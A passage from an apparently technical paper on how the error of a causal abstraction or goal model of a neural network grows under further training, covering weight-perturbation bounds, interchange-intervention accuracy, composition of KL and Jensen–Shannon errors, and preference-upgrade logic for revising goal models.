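The logit argument applies only to the output. If τ reads *Belief* in a goal model from the sign of a weighted sum of activations, *Belief* has a separate margin, equal to the distance of that sum from zero. An update can flip *Belief* even when the logits move too little to change the output.

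### From weights to activations

A developer who hasn't yet run any interventions on the updated network knows only how much the weights changed. The usual way from there to the activations goes layer by layer. Let W_j be the weight matrix of layer j and U_j the change that the update makes to it. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. At each layer the new weights act on an activation that has already shifted, and the change in the weights acts on the old activation, so

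shift after layer j ≤ ‖W_j + U_j‖ × shift before it + ‖U_j‖ × length of the old activation before it.

ReLU between the layers doesn't spoil this, because it never moves two vectors further apart or makes one longer. For three linear layers of norm 2, an input of length 1 and a change of norm 0.01 in every layer, the limits are:

| Layer | Length of old activation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
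| 2 | 4 | 2.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.0401 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.01 × 0.0401 + 0.01 × 4 ≈ 0.1206 |

The output moves by at most 0.121. For d such layers, the bound is 2.01^d − 2^d, or about 173 million for thirty layers.

Bounds of this form are well established. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) proves one by induction over the layers, for updates that change each of d layers by at most 1/d of its norm, and uses it to limit the change in the margin between two outputs. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) applies the same reasoning directly to the difference between two logits. This difference is better to bound than the logits themselves, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the answer. In *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), the bound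 for deep linear networks is a product over the relative changes of the layers. In the thirty-layer example, where each layer changes by 0.5%, that bound limits the shift to about 16% of the longest possible output. Since the longest possible output is 2³⁰, the bound still allows a shift of about 170 million.

Some networks reach the bound. If each of thirty layers doubles its input and the update changes the factor from 2 to 2.01, the output for an input of length 1 moves by 173 million. Other networks with the same norms stay far below the bound. Suppose each of the thirty layers instead sends the pair (p, q) to (2q, p/2). Each layer has norm 2, but two in a row cancel out, so the network returns its input unchanged. If the update raises both coefficients by 0.01, each layer sends (p, q) to (2.01q, 0.51p). Each pair of layers then multiplies the input by 2.01 × 0.51 = 1.0251, and fifteen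 pairs multiply it by 1.45, so an output of length 1 moves by 0.45.

No other update of that size does much worse. If the first coordinate is measured in units twice as large, each layer only swaps the two numbers, so its norm is 1. An update of norm 0.01 has norm at most 0.02 in those units. Thirty layers then shift the output by at most 1.02³⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.81, and converting back to the old units at most doubles that. The 173 million came from multiplying the norms as if every layer stretched the same direction.

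A developer therefore cannot tell from a very large bound whether the error has grown. To protect a logit gap of 1 in the thirty-layer example using norms alone, the developer would have to limit the change in each layer to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is far too small to register in most 32-bit weights of ordinary size.

Bounds for real transformers can be much larger. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports on models trained with an enforced limit on how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of a standard baseline raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. Bounds on the response to a change in the weights also become very large, because they too involve products of the layers' norms.

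An intervention can reduce the number of factors in the product. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) gives a separate bound for each intervention in linear causal models, which excludes changes to the equations of overwritten variables. Let A be the matrix that gives the model's response under the intervention, and let γ be the largest norm of A times the remaining change in the weights. When γ is below 1, the response changes by at most ‖A‖γ/(1 − γ). For small changes in the weights, this bound is nearly proportional to the change. In the thirty-layer example, overwriting all of layer 27 with a fixed vector of length 1 leaves three layers and lowers the limit from 173 million to 0.121.

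### Estimates at the current weights

Instead of multiplying norms, one can measure how sensitive the output is at the weights the network actually has. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that an update can change the answer on an input only if

m ≤ √2 · C · ‖Δθ‖,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the whole weight change, written as one vector, and C is the largest factor by which a weight change can move the logits. For one image and an 18-layer image classifier, the logit gap was 2.55 and they estimated C at about 564. They then removed growing shares of the weights. At 10% the right-hand side was 1.61, too small for the answer to change. From 11% on, the inequality no longer excluded a change, but the answer flipped only at 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 72.87. At 16% the logit gap had shrunk by 1.32, and the bound had allowed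 for 57.77.

An overestimate by a factor of 44 is still large, but it is a great improvement on the thirty-layer example. It is also less rigorous, because Evans and Tanner estimated C from the slope at particular weights, while the theorem requires a value that holds at every point on the path from the old weights to the new. The figures also come from a single image and from a network trained to change its answer when someone removes enough weights.

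An update's effect depends on which layer it changes as well as on its size. For a five-layer network, Evans and Tanner computed the smallest change to a single layer that would produce a chosen flip. It was 0.421 for the first layer and 0.104 for the fourth.

One can also track the direction of the update. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) approximate the change in a logit gap by multiplying each weight change by the slope of the gap with respect to that weight and summing the results. Changes that pull the gap in opposite directions then cancel, whereas a norm bound adds their sizes. They use the approximation to choose small repairs to text classifiers. Because it is accurate only near the current weights, they recalculate it after each step and check the final network by running it.

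Asiaee goes to second order, in an estimate of what *Causal Mechanism Reduction* calls replacement risk, the damage done by replacing part of a network:

Q = average over inputs of ( g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ ).

Here δ is the change in a layer's activations, g is the gradient of the chosen measure of damage with respect to those activations, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Asiaee derives this for units replaced by constants or by functions of other units, with the trained weights held fixed. For a training update, δ can be the shift that the update causes at one layer, if the later layers stay the same. If they change too, g and H have to be derivatives with respect to the weights, and δ has to be the change in the weights. Asiaee doesn't test either use.

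When damage is measured as the squared change in the logits, g is zero, because making no update already gives the minimum. The rest of Q estimates D, and this estimate can be substituted directly into the limit on disagreement above. A developer can then roughly estimate how much a small update lowers IIA without multiplying the norms of thirty layers.

The swapping network shows how much closer such estimates can come. Its output actually moves by 0.450. The slope at the old weights predicts a movement of 0.375, and adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.442. Both estimates are too low, so neither is an upper bound.

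Turning the second-order estimate into a bound requires a limit on the remainder, the part the estimate leaves out. Asiaee's limit grows with the cube of the change in activation, and for ReLU networks its constant again contains the product of the later layers' norms, cubed. Ten later layers of norm 2 contribute a factor of up to about a billion. The limit holds only if the change switches no ReLU unit on or off.

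Keeping only the diagonal of H, a common way to save computation, makes matters worse because it scores each unit as if the others stayed fixed. In a small image classifier, Asiaee found that the norm of the off-diagonal entries was 85% of the norm of the whole matrix, on average over blocks of 32 units. Removing half of the units in two steps instead of one, and recomputing the scores in between, raised IIA from 0.584 to 0.614. A training update usually changes all the units of a layer together, so the off-diagonal entries are likely to matter there too.

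### Inserted values that move with the network

Proposition 5.2 compares two networks under the same intervention, with the same numbers written into both. But *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) specifies an interchange intervention only by the variables to overwrite and the input that supplies the values, so the same intervention inserts different numbers after an update.

The extra term is easy to derive, though none of the works above does so for this case. Let G(s) be the values that the old network computes at the patched neurons on source s. Let F(b, v) be the old network's state on base b with the values v written there. Primes mark the updated network. Then

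F′(b, G′(s)) − F(b, G(s)) = [ F′(b, G(s)) − F(b, G(s)) ] + [ F′(b, G′(s)) − F′(b, G(s)) ].

In the first bracket, both networks receive the old numbers, so its length is at most α. The second bracket is the response of the updated network to the shift in the inserted values. If that shift is at most σ, and the updated network turns it into a change of state at most λ times as large, the second bracket is at most λσ. The high-level prediction stays put, because the high-level model computes its own source values and nobody has changed its equations. With a Lipschitz constant K for τ,

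new error ≤ old error + K(α + λσ).

In the three-layer example, suppose an experimenter overwrites the entire first layer. If the inserted values stay as they were before the update, the changes to the last two layers move the output by at most (2.01² − 2²) × 2 = 0.0802. The inserted values themselves shift by at most 0.01, which moves the output by at most another 2.01² × 0.01 = 0.0404. The total is 0.1206, the same as for an ordinary run, because overwriting a whole layer with source values is equivalent to running the network on the source input. If the experimenter overwrites only half of the neurons, the patched activation combines values from two runs and can be √2 times as long as either, so the bound rises to 0.171.

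For labels, the condition becomes m > 2(ε + λσ), where ε bounds how far the logits move when both networks receive the old numbers, and λ now measures the effect on the logits alone. Hsu and colleagues prove a closely related result for text classifiers. Shifting the vector that enters the second-to-last layer cannot change the answer if the shift's length is at most the logit gap divided by 2L, where L is the product of the last two layers' norms. If both norms are 2 and the logit gap is 1, the inserted values can shift by up to 0.125 without changing the answer.

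When an update changes only the layers before the patch, and the patch covers a whole layer, the extra term accounts for the update's entire effect on the output, because patching in the old values would leave everything after the patch unchanged.

An experimenter could remove the extra term by saving the source activations before the update and inserting those, but the test would then use values that the updated network may no longer produce. As an extreme example, suppose an update multiplies the first-layer weights of the thirteen-variable network by 200. The circuit still matches exactly if the experimenter records new source values. But suppose the experimenter uses a base input whose first pair differs, so that a = 200, and inserts a saved value of b = 1 for a second pair that also differs. The circuit then predicts True, but the network computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which τ translates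 to False.

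## How the error adds up over many updates

A developer who tests a high-level model once and then keeps training produces a sequence of networks L₀, L₁, …, L_T. Suppose the high-level model H and the map τ stay fixed throughout. Let α_t be the largest distance between the states that L_{t−1} and L_t reach under any permitted intervention. An update here can be a gradient step or a whole fine-tuning run, provided that α_t covers everything that changed between the two networks. If τ has a Lipschitz constant K, each update adds at most Kα_t to the error by the one-update bound, and applying that bound T times gives

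d_τ(L_T, H) ≤ d_τ(L₀, H) + K(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

Beckers and colleagues do not chain their proposition, but one can do so by applying it repeatedly. If τ has a threshold and no K exists, their stretch factor k can replace K, provided k is the largest factor in any of the T updates. Each change enters the sum once, and later updates do not amplify it as long as H stays fixed. If H is revised along with the network, the error can grow geometrically.

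### When the sum stays finite

The bound levels off only if the changes shrink fast enough. The table gives the most that training can have added to the error under three patterns of change, when the first update contributes Kα₁ = 0.01.

| Contribution of update t | After 100 updates | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/t² | 0.0163 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |
| 0.01/t | 0.052 | 0.098 | 0.144 |
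| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

If update t contributes an error of 0.01/t², the total never exceeds 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.0164. If it contributes 0.01/t, the total grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of updates T, although it would take about 10⁴³ updates to reach 1. In general, contributions proportional to 1/tᵖ have a finite sum exactly when p is greater than 1.

The timing of the test also matters. If the developer tests the network after n updates and the changes shrink as 1/t², all later training can add less than 0.01/n to the error. If they shrink as 1/t, another n updates can add 0.007, however large n is. A developer who fine-tunes the same network every month on new data is probably closer to the last row, since nothing makes the twentieth run change the network less than the first did.

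The changes from successive updates can add up without limit even if the learning rate falls. The classical conditions for stochastic gradient descent to converge require learning rates with an infinite sum, such as 1/t, because training could otherwise stall before it reaches a solution. With such rates, the changes have a finite sum only if the gradients also shrink.

### Path length and end-to-end distance

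The sum of the α_t is the length of the path that training took. The error depends only on where the path ended, so the developer can also apply the one-update bound once, to the first and last networks:

d_τ(L_T, H) ≤ d_τ(L₀, H) + Kα₀ₜ.

Here α₀ₜ is the largest distance between the states of L₀ and L_T. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the path length, and it can be far less. If 1,000 updates alternately raise and lower one activation by 0.01, the path length is 10, but α₀ₜ is 0 and the final error equals the initial error. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so α₀ₜ typically grows more slowly than the path length.

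The looser bound is still useful because a developer can limit the path length in advance by limiting every step. To compute the end-to-end distance, the developer needs a saved copy of L₀ and has to run both networks under the same interventions. Measuring the path between saved checkpoints gives a value between the end-to-end distance and the full path length, since leaving out a checkpoint can shorten the measured path but never lengthen it. Path lengths measured from hourly and daily checkpoints are therefore not comparable.

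*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) found that the overlap between two checkpoints fell as the gap between them widened, with a rank correlation of −0.81 over 1,404 measurements. The last checkpoints had only close neighbours to compare with, so twelve of the constructs under study appeared to settle only because training had ended. A construct now counts as settled only if comparisons at two different spacings agree.

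The same paper describes a possible case of a long path with a short end-to-end distance. The model's behaviour settled during training, but the neurons that produced it kept changing. One conjecture in the paper is that gradient noise moves the network within a region of equivalent implementations. The path length would then grow as long as training continued, while the end-to-end distance could not exceed the width of the region. That width might still be large enough to invalidate a τ defined on particular neurons. The data do not show what confines the motion, and the paper proposes training one model twice on the same corpus, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one.

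### Telling a growing error from a growing bound

Both inequalities limit the error from above, and neither implies that it grows. A lower limit needs a short derivation of its own. Let β be the largest distance between the old and the new translated states, τ(L₀(u, i)) and τ(L_T(u, i)), and write e₀ and e_T for the worst-case errors before and after. If the translation of inputs is fixed, then

β − e₀ ≤ e_T ≤ β + e₀.

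For any input and permitted intervention, the high-level prediction is the same before and after training. The old translated state lies within e₀ of that prediction and the new one within e_T, so the two states are at most e₀ + e_T apart, which proves the left inequality. The right inequality is the one-update bound with β in place of Kα₀ₜ.

An experimenter can conclude that the error grows if the translated states keep moving away from their starting points, but not merely because the states have followed a long path.

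Some evidence suggests that real changes do not simply cancel. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports on a recurrent network trained on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. With replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into later training, the network's activity at two checkpoints grew steadily less similar as the number of tasks between them increased, with similarity falling to 0.59 at the widest separation. Without replay, activity at distant checkpoints was nearly uncorrelated, and each new task largely overwrote the earlier ones.

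These figures describe activity, but τ may ignore the directions in which the activity changed. Average activity was better preserved than the precise timing of individual units, so the output of a τ that uses averages would probably have changed less than the output of one that uses single units.

The linear bound is exact when every update moves the same translated value in the same direction by the full amount that K allows. Suppose τ computes *Belief* as the average of 100 activations, and every update raises all of them by 0.01. Then α_t is 0.1, K is 0.1, and the translated value rises by 0.01 each time.

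How this affects the error depends on the initial mistakes. If *Belief* started out 0.05 too low everywhere, the first five updates remove the error, and after ten it is back at 0.05, while the bound allows 0.15. If *Belief* started out 0.05 too low on some inputs and 0.05 too high on others, the worst-case error after ten updates reaches the bound of 0.15. The worst-case error is more likely than the error on any particular input to follow the linear bound, because drift in either direction makes some mistake worse. The error cannot exceed the largest possible distance between high-level states.

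### Each network as an abstraction of the next

The question can also be framed as one of composing abstractions. Beckers and colleagues show that if two models differ only in their equations, each is an approximate abstraction of the other. The map between them leaves every state unchanged, and the error is the largest distance between their states. Consecutive networks in training differ only in their equations, so L_T approximately abstracts to L_{T−1}, which approximately abstracts to L_{T−2}, and so on up to L₀ and then H.

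Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact abstractions compose, so a chain of steps that each introduce no error has no error overall. For approximate abstractions, how the errors combine depends on how error is measured. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that a common measure can fail badly.

Their model M has two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, and a room temperature T from 1 to 100. Someone picks both settings at random, independently of each other. The probability that T equals n is proportional to

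- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is at 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting.

A simpler model M′ drops the influence of the second air conditioner and otherwise matches M as closely as possible. A still simpler model M″ also drops the influence of the first. Now set both air conditioners to 100 and compare what the three models predict. Rischel and Weichwald do so with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

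KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(n) ln( P(n)/Q(n) ),

which is 0 when the distributions agree.

| Models compared | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| M and M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| M′ and M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| M and M″ | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The KL divergence over both steps together is about two and a half times the sum of the divergences for each step. M predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and M″ does so in 1.2%, according to the paper's formulas, although the paper itself gives 0.01%. The Jensen–Shannon figures use natural logarithms and would each be a fifth larger in base 2.

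The failure comes from the weights in the KL formula. The total splits exactly into

KL(M‖M″) = KL(M‖M′) + Σ M(n) ln( M′(n)/M″(n) ).

The last term resembles the divergence of the second step, but it weights each temperature by its probability under M instead of M′. Temperatures of 4 and above are about a hundred times less likely under M″ than under M′. This discrepancy contributes only 0.16 to the second step's divergence, because those temperatures make up 3.5% of cases under M′, but it contributes 0.77 to the last term, because they make up 17% under M. The last term is 1.30 in total, compared with 0.39 for the second step's divergence.

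The gap between the total divergence and the divergences of the two steps has no upper limit. Rischel and Weichwald prove this with three distributions over the positive whole numbers, proportional to 1/n², 1/n³ and 1/2ⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio between the last two grows in proportion to n. Weighting it by 1/n³ gives terms of about 1/n², which have a finite sum, but weighting it by 1/n² gives terms of about 1/n, which do not. Both steps have finite divergences, while the total is infinite. Mixing the distributions makes the two steps as small as desired and leaves the total infinite, and cutting the distributions off at a large enough n makes every divergence finite. So for any ε > 0 and any K, there are two steps with divergences below ε and a total above K.

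### Many small steps

Training usually changes a network in many small steps, which makes the problem with KL easier to miss. Suppose a network refuses a certain request 50% of the time, and 100 updates each raise that share by 0.4 percentage points, bringing it to 90%. The calculation below is not in the works cited here, but it follows directly from the definitions.

| Measure | Sum over 100 updates | Between first and last network |
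|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0044 | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Adding up the KL divergences understates the change by a factor of more than 100. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so halving a step cuts its divergence to about a quarter. Training in smaller steps can therefore make the sum as small as you like, even though the network ends up in the same place. Mean squared error has the same property, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence unless you take its square root. For example, a hundred steps with a squared distance of 0.0001 each add up to 0.01, but the squared distance between the start and the end can be 1.

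This matters because some reinforcement learning methods limit each update by its KL divergence from the previous policy. Such a limit can still be used to bound the total change. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance for each update is at most √(KL/2), and the overall distance is at most the sum of the distances for each update. Applying this conversion to each of the 100 updates and adding the results gives 0.46, a valid bound on the true distance of 0.40.

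Méloux and colleagues instead correct the KL sum directly. For distributions P, Q and R, the excess of KL(P‖R) over the two steps is at most

2 × TV(P, Q) × the largest absolute value of ln(Q/R).

This allows an excess of about 2.0 for the air conditioners, and the actual excess is 0.91. The correction is finite only if the ratio of Q to R is bounded, and the ratio is unbounded for the distributions in the unboundedness proof.

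### Measures with an additive bound

The errors from successive updates can be added to bound the total error if the distance used to measure them satisfies the triangle inequality and never increases when two distributions pass through the same map. The Jensen–Shannon distance has both properties. Its square measures how much one outcome reveals about which of two equally likely models produced it. Applying τ to the outcome cannot add information about which model produced it, so the distance cannot increase.

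Rischel and Weichwald use these properties to prove that if one abstraction has error e and the next has error e′, the composite has error at most e + e′. Their error is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance over all choices of high-level variables to set. Zennaro and colleagues prove the same inequality for their interventional consistency error, both for each choice of variables and for the supremum over all choices.

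These bounds do not contain the stretch factor K that appears in the bound for worst-case distances. Rischel and Weichwald note that ordinary distances also add up without a stretch factor if only maps that never increase distances are allowed, which means K ≤ 1 in the notation used here.

Without K, though, the bound is usually too loose to be useful for neural networks. Even a tiny update shifts most activations slightly, so on a finite set of inputs the old and new activation vectors usually have no exact value in common. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the networks is then at its maximum. The developer can get a useful bound by translating both networks' states through τ before comparing them. The total variation distance between the translated distributions is at most the share of inputs on which the update changes the translated state.

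The additive bound can be exact or far too high. In the air-conditioner example, both simplifications move probability towards a temperature of 1, so their total variation distances of 0.22 and 0.16 add up to the combined distance of 0.38. But Zennaro and colleagues prove by counterexample that a second step can remove the error of the first. Their final model has the same mechanism as the original and only the intermediate model differs, so both steps have positive errors and the composite has none. Errors also cancel in training whenever one fine-tuning run undoes another.

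Errors add along a sequence of models, but not across the variables of one model. The error can be zero when the experimenter sets *Preference* alone and zero when the experimenter sets *Belief* alone, yet positive when the experimenter sets both. In the general version of this counterexample, a variable that the high-level model omits adds noise to the result of each single intervention but not to the result of the joint one. The list of interventions therefore has to include every one the developer cares about from the start.

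Méloux and colleagues prove an additive bound for an average over interventions. If B abstracts A and C abstracts B, then

CAE(A, C) ≤ CAE(A, B) + CAE(B, C),

with total variation as the measure of dissimilarity. An average depends on how often each intervention occurs, so the theorem assumes that the distributions of interventions are compatible. In the bottom-up variant, an experimenter who draws interventions on A and translates them must obtain the same distribution as one who draws interventions on B directly. In the top-down variant, choosing an intervention on B for each one on C, and then one on A, must give the same mix as going from C to A in one step. The intermediate draws must also match the distributions used to measure each step.

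Training can easily violate this assumption. Let A be the updated network and B the old one. When source activations are recomputed after an update, the values inserted into A differ from those inserted into B. If the experimenter identifies each interchange intervention by its base and source inputs, the same pairs apply to both networks, and the distance between A and B includes the shift in the inserted values.

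### Broken and repaired interventions

For interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the natural measure of change is the share of sampled interventions on which an update changes the network's output. Call it D_t. No update can lower IIA by more than this share, so

IIA(L_T) ≥ IIA(L₀) − (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T).

This bound is exact if every changed output breaks an intervention that had succeeded until then. If each update breaks another 1% of all interventions and repairs none, an IIA of 1 falls to 0 after 100 updates.

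More plausibly, each update breaks a share b of the interventions that currently succeed and repairs a share r of those that currently fail. This gives a simple model, worked out here from first principles:

IIA(L_{t+1}) = (1 − b) IIA(L_t) + r (1 − IIA(L_t)).

Setting the two accuracies equal shows that IIA settles at s = r/(b + r). The difference from s shrinks by a factor of 1 − b − r with each update, so

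IIA(L_t) = s + (IIA(L₀) − s)(1 − b − r)ᵗ.

Starting from an IIA of 1, with b = 0.01:

| Share of failures repaired per update | After 10 updates | After 100 updates | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The middle row describes a task with two possible answers where each update flips 1% of the outputs at random. A flip makes a correct answer wrong but also corrects a wrong one, so IIA falls only to chance level. The first row can therefore apply to such a task only for a limited time, unless something pushes the network towards systematically wrong answers.

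In the last row, IIA stays at 0.90 while the chained bound falls to 0 after 50 updates. Each update breaks 0.9% of all interventions and repairs another 0.9%, so IIA does not change, but D_t is 0.018 and the bound drops by that amount each time. Comparing the first and last networks directly gives a bound of 0.72, because over a long period only about 18% of interventions end up with a different output (if there are two possible answers). This bound is still below 0.90 because it subtracts repairs as well as breaks. A developer who counts the two separately can calculate the new IIA exactly by adding the repairs to the old IIA and subtracting the breaks.

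In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and Bethge (2025) count both the test answers that went from right to wrong after further training and those that went from wrong to right. On multiple-choice tests, they subtract the changes expected from random guessing. Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning applied to base models produced moderate to large gains on mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting overall. Further pretraining on a specialised domain produced moderate forgetting and fewer gains. Repairs are thus common enough that a model that assumes none (r = 0) would be misleading for test answers. Interchange interventions may not recover at similar rates, because a network can return to the right answer through a different computation.

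The model also assumes that all successful interventions are equally likely to break, but in practice those with small logit gaps break more easily. Suppose 10% of interventions each have a 10% chance of breaking at every update, and the other 90% never break. The first update then breaks 1% of interventions, as in the table, but IIA never falls below 0.90, even without repairs. A developer who measured only the first update could not tell whether to expect an IIA of 0.37 or 0.90 after 100 updates.

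Two networks can also both have an IIA of 0.90 for different reasons. If only the fragile interventions break and none recover, the same interventions keep failing, and the developer can identify the inputs on which the high-level model is unreliable. If interventions constantly break and recover at the rates in the last row, about four-fifths of today's failures succeed 20 updates later, and other interventions fail instead. The developer can tell these cases apart by rerunning the same interventions after each update instead of drawing a new sample.

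## When the goal model is revised along with the network

Developers often train a network further to change its goals, for instance by fine-tuning an assistant to prefer an honest answer to a pleasing one. If the training works, the old goal model no longer describes the network accurately, so the developer has to revise it too. The revised model's error then depends on how well the revision matches the change in the network, and on how it affects mistakes already in the goal model.

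### Preference upgrades

A simple goal model ranks a finite set of outcomes. Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, call a change to such a ranking a preference upgrade. Their first example is someone who is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home until a friend suggests the trip. A link from outcome s to outcome t means that t is at least as good as s, and indifference means links in both directions. Accepting the suggestion deletes every link that ranks an outcome without the trip at least as high as one with it. A suggestion adds no links, so someone who couldn't compare the two options before still can't. A command ("Take that trip!") adds the missing links.

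A radical upgrade by a property φ ranks all outcomes with φ above all the others and keeps the old order within each group. Here, φ is the property that the developer wants to promote. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies this upgrade to an agent's desires. In its logic, a property is an agent's goal if it holds in all of the agent's most desirable outcomes. A radical upgrade by honesty therefore makes honesty a goal, provided at least one outcome is honest. The lower ranks matter too, because they determine what the agent wants when its favourite outcomes are unattainable.

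A reduction axiom translates a statement about the upgraded ranking into one about the old ranking. Take an outcome s and a property ψ that does not itself refer to preferences. After a radical upgrade by φ, some outcome at least as good as s has ψ exactly when one of these conditions held beforehand:

- s has φ, and some outcome at least as good as s has both φ and ψ;
- s lacks φ, and some outcome at least as good as s has ψ but not φ;
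- s lacks φ, and some outcome anywhere in the ranking has both φ and ψ.

These axioms let a developer work out the effect of an upgrade before making it, and handle a series of upgrades by removing them from the statement one at a time. Van Benthem and Liu show that reduction axioms exist for every upgrade that can be defined by testing outcomes for properties and by combining or chaining links a fixed number of times. The axioms are exact, but they describe only the goal model, so they do not establish whether training changes the network in the same way.

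### A recurrence for the error

An update here is a whole fine-tuning run that aims at one revision of the goal model. Let N_t be the network after t updates, G_t the developer's goal model at that point, and R_t the next revision, so that G_{t+1} = R_t(G_t). Let g(N) be the goal model that an experimenter reads off network N. To read off a ranking, the experimenter can intervene so that the network faces each pair of outcomes in turn, and translate its choices with τ. The error is the distance between the two goal models,

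E(t) = d( g(N_t), G_t ).

The commutation error of an update is the distance between the results of two routes from the old network to a new goal model. One route trains the network and then reads off its goal model. The other reads off the goal model first and then revises it. Let ε be the largest commutation error of any update:

d( g(N_{t+1}), R_t(g(N_t)) ) ≤ ε.

Let λ be the largest factor by which a revision can increase the distance between two goal models. The triangle inequality then gives

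E(t+1) ≤ d( g(N_{t+1}), R_t(g(N_t)) ) + d( R_t(g(N_t)), R_t(G_t) ) ≤ ε + λE(t).

This derivation is not in the works cited here, but it needs nothing beyond the definitions. Applying the inequality t times gives

E(t) ≤ λᵗE(0) + ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹).

If λ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the bound approaches ε/(1 − λ). If λ equals 1, the bound is E(0) + tε. If λ is above 1, both terms grow geometrically. The table shows the bound for a goal model that starts out correct, with ε = 0.01.

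| λ | After 10 updates | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With λ = 1.1, an initial error is enough to make the bound too loose to be useful, even if every later update matches its revision perfectly. If E(0) is 0.01, the bound reaches 1.17 after 50 updates. When the goal model is fixed, the revision does nothing, so λ is 1 and the errors add up.

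The developer can calculate λ without a network, because it depends only on the revision and on the distance between goal models. Suppose each goal model assigns a utility to every outcome, and the distance between two goal models is the largest difference between their utilities for the same outcome. Adding a bonus of 5 to every honest outcome leaves these differences unchanged, so λ is 1. Replacing each utility u with 0.9u + 0.1v, where v is a target chosen by the developer, shrinks every difference by a tenth, so λ is 0.9. But each such revision also shrinks the influence of the original utilities by a tenth, so errors about the original goals shrink only as fast as the influence of those goals.

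### Radical upgrades and forgotten preferences

For rankings without ties, a natural distance is the number of pairs of outcomes that the two rankings order differently. For each such pair, the goal model predicts the wrong choice. Eight outcomes form 28 pairs, so a distance of 7 means that a quarter of the predictions are wrong.

A radical upgrade by φ cannot increase this distance. If only one outcome in a pair has φ, both rankings place that outcome higher after the upgrade, so any disagreement about the pair disappears. If both outcomes have φ or both lack it, each ranking keeps its old order for the pair. λ is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 whenever all the disagreements are between outcomes that both have φ or both lack it.

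A suggestion also leaves λ at 1, but it repairs nothing in rankings without ties. If one ranking puts the honest outcome higher and the other puts it lower, the suggestion deletes the link in the second ranking without replacing it, so only the first ranking still has a preference.

On its own, λ = 1 allows the error to grow by ε with every update. A better bound is possible if the upgrades vary enough that, in every run of r successive upgrades, each pair is separated at least once, meaning that some upgrade promotes a property that one of the two outcomes has and the other lacks. Suppose the network and the goal model disagree about a pair after at least r updates. The last upgrade that separated the pair removed any earlier disagreement about it. The present disagreement must therefore come from a commutation error at that update or a later one, which leaves at most r updates to blame.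 Each of them can put at most ε pairs in the wrong order, so

E(t) ≤ rε.

If the goal model was correct at the start, this bound also holds during the first r updates.

For example, suppose the eight outcomes are answers that may be honest or not, safe or not, and short or not. The developer promotes honesty, safety and shortness in turn, and each training run introduces an error in at most one pair. Any two outcomes differ in at least one of these properties, so r is 3, and at most 3 of the 28 predictions are wrong after 3,000 runs. If the developer promotes only honesty, 12 of the pairs contain two honest or two dishonest answers, and no upgrade ever separates them. The error can then grow by one pair per run until all 12 are wrong.

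This bound requires the developer to restate the whole ranking every r upgrades. *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) studies sequences of radical upgrades, which logicians also call lexicographic revisions. The latest upgrade that separates two outcomes fixes their order, and earlier upgrades only break ties. If the last r upgrades separate every pair, the resulting ranking is the same regardless of the network's ranking before them.

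In the example, the property promoted last always comes first in the new ranking, so the developer should promote the most important property last in each round. If the developer stopped after promoting "short", the goal model would rank every short answer above every long one, however dishonest the short one is.

Preferences survive longer when the upgrades leave some ties. Liberatore proves that, of two radical upgrades applied to an empty ranking, the first is redundant only if its property is always true, always false, or equivalent to the second property or its negation. After an upgrade by honesty and then one by safety, honesty still decides between two equally safe answers, so mistakes about which of them is honest also survive.

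### How a conservative upgrade multiplies errors

A conservative upgrade by φ moves only the best outcome with φ to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. It can greatly magnify a small mistake, even though it looks like the more cautious choice because it changes fewer preferences. Suppose the outcomes a and b have φ, while x₁, x₂ and x₃ lack it, and the network and the goal model disagree only about a and b. The table lists the outcomes from best to worst.

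| | Network's ranking | Goal model's ranking | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x₁, x₂, x₃, a, b | x₁, x₂, x₃, b, a | 1 |
| After a conservative upgrade | a, x₁, x₂, x₃, b | b, x₁, x₂, x₃, a | 7 |
| After a radical upgrade | a, b, x₁, x₂, x₃ | b, a, x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 |

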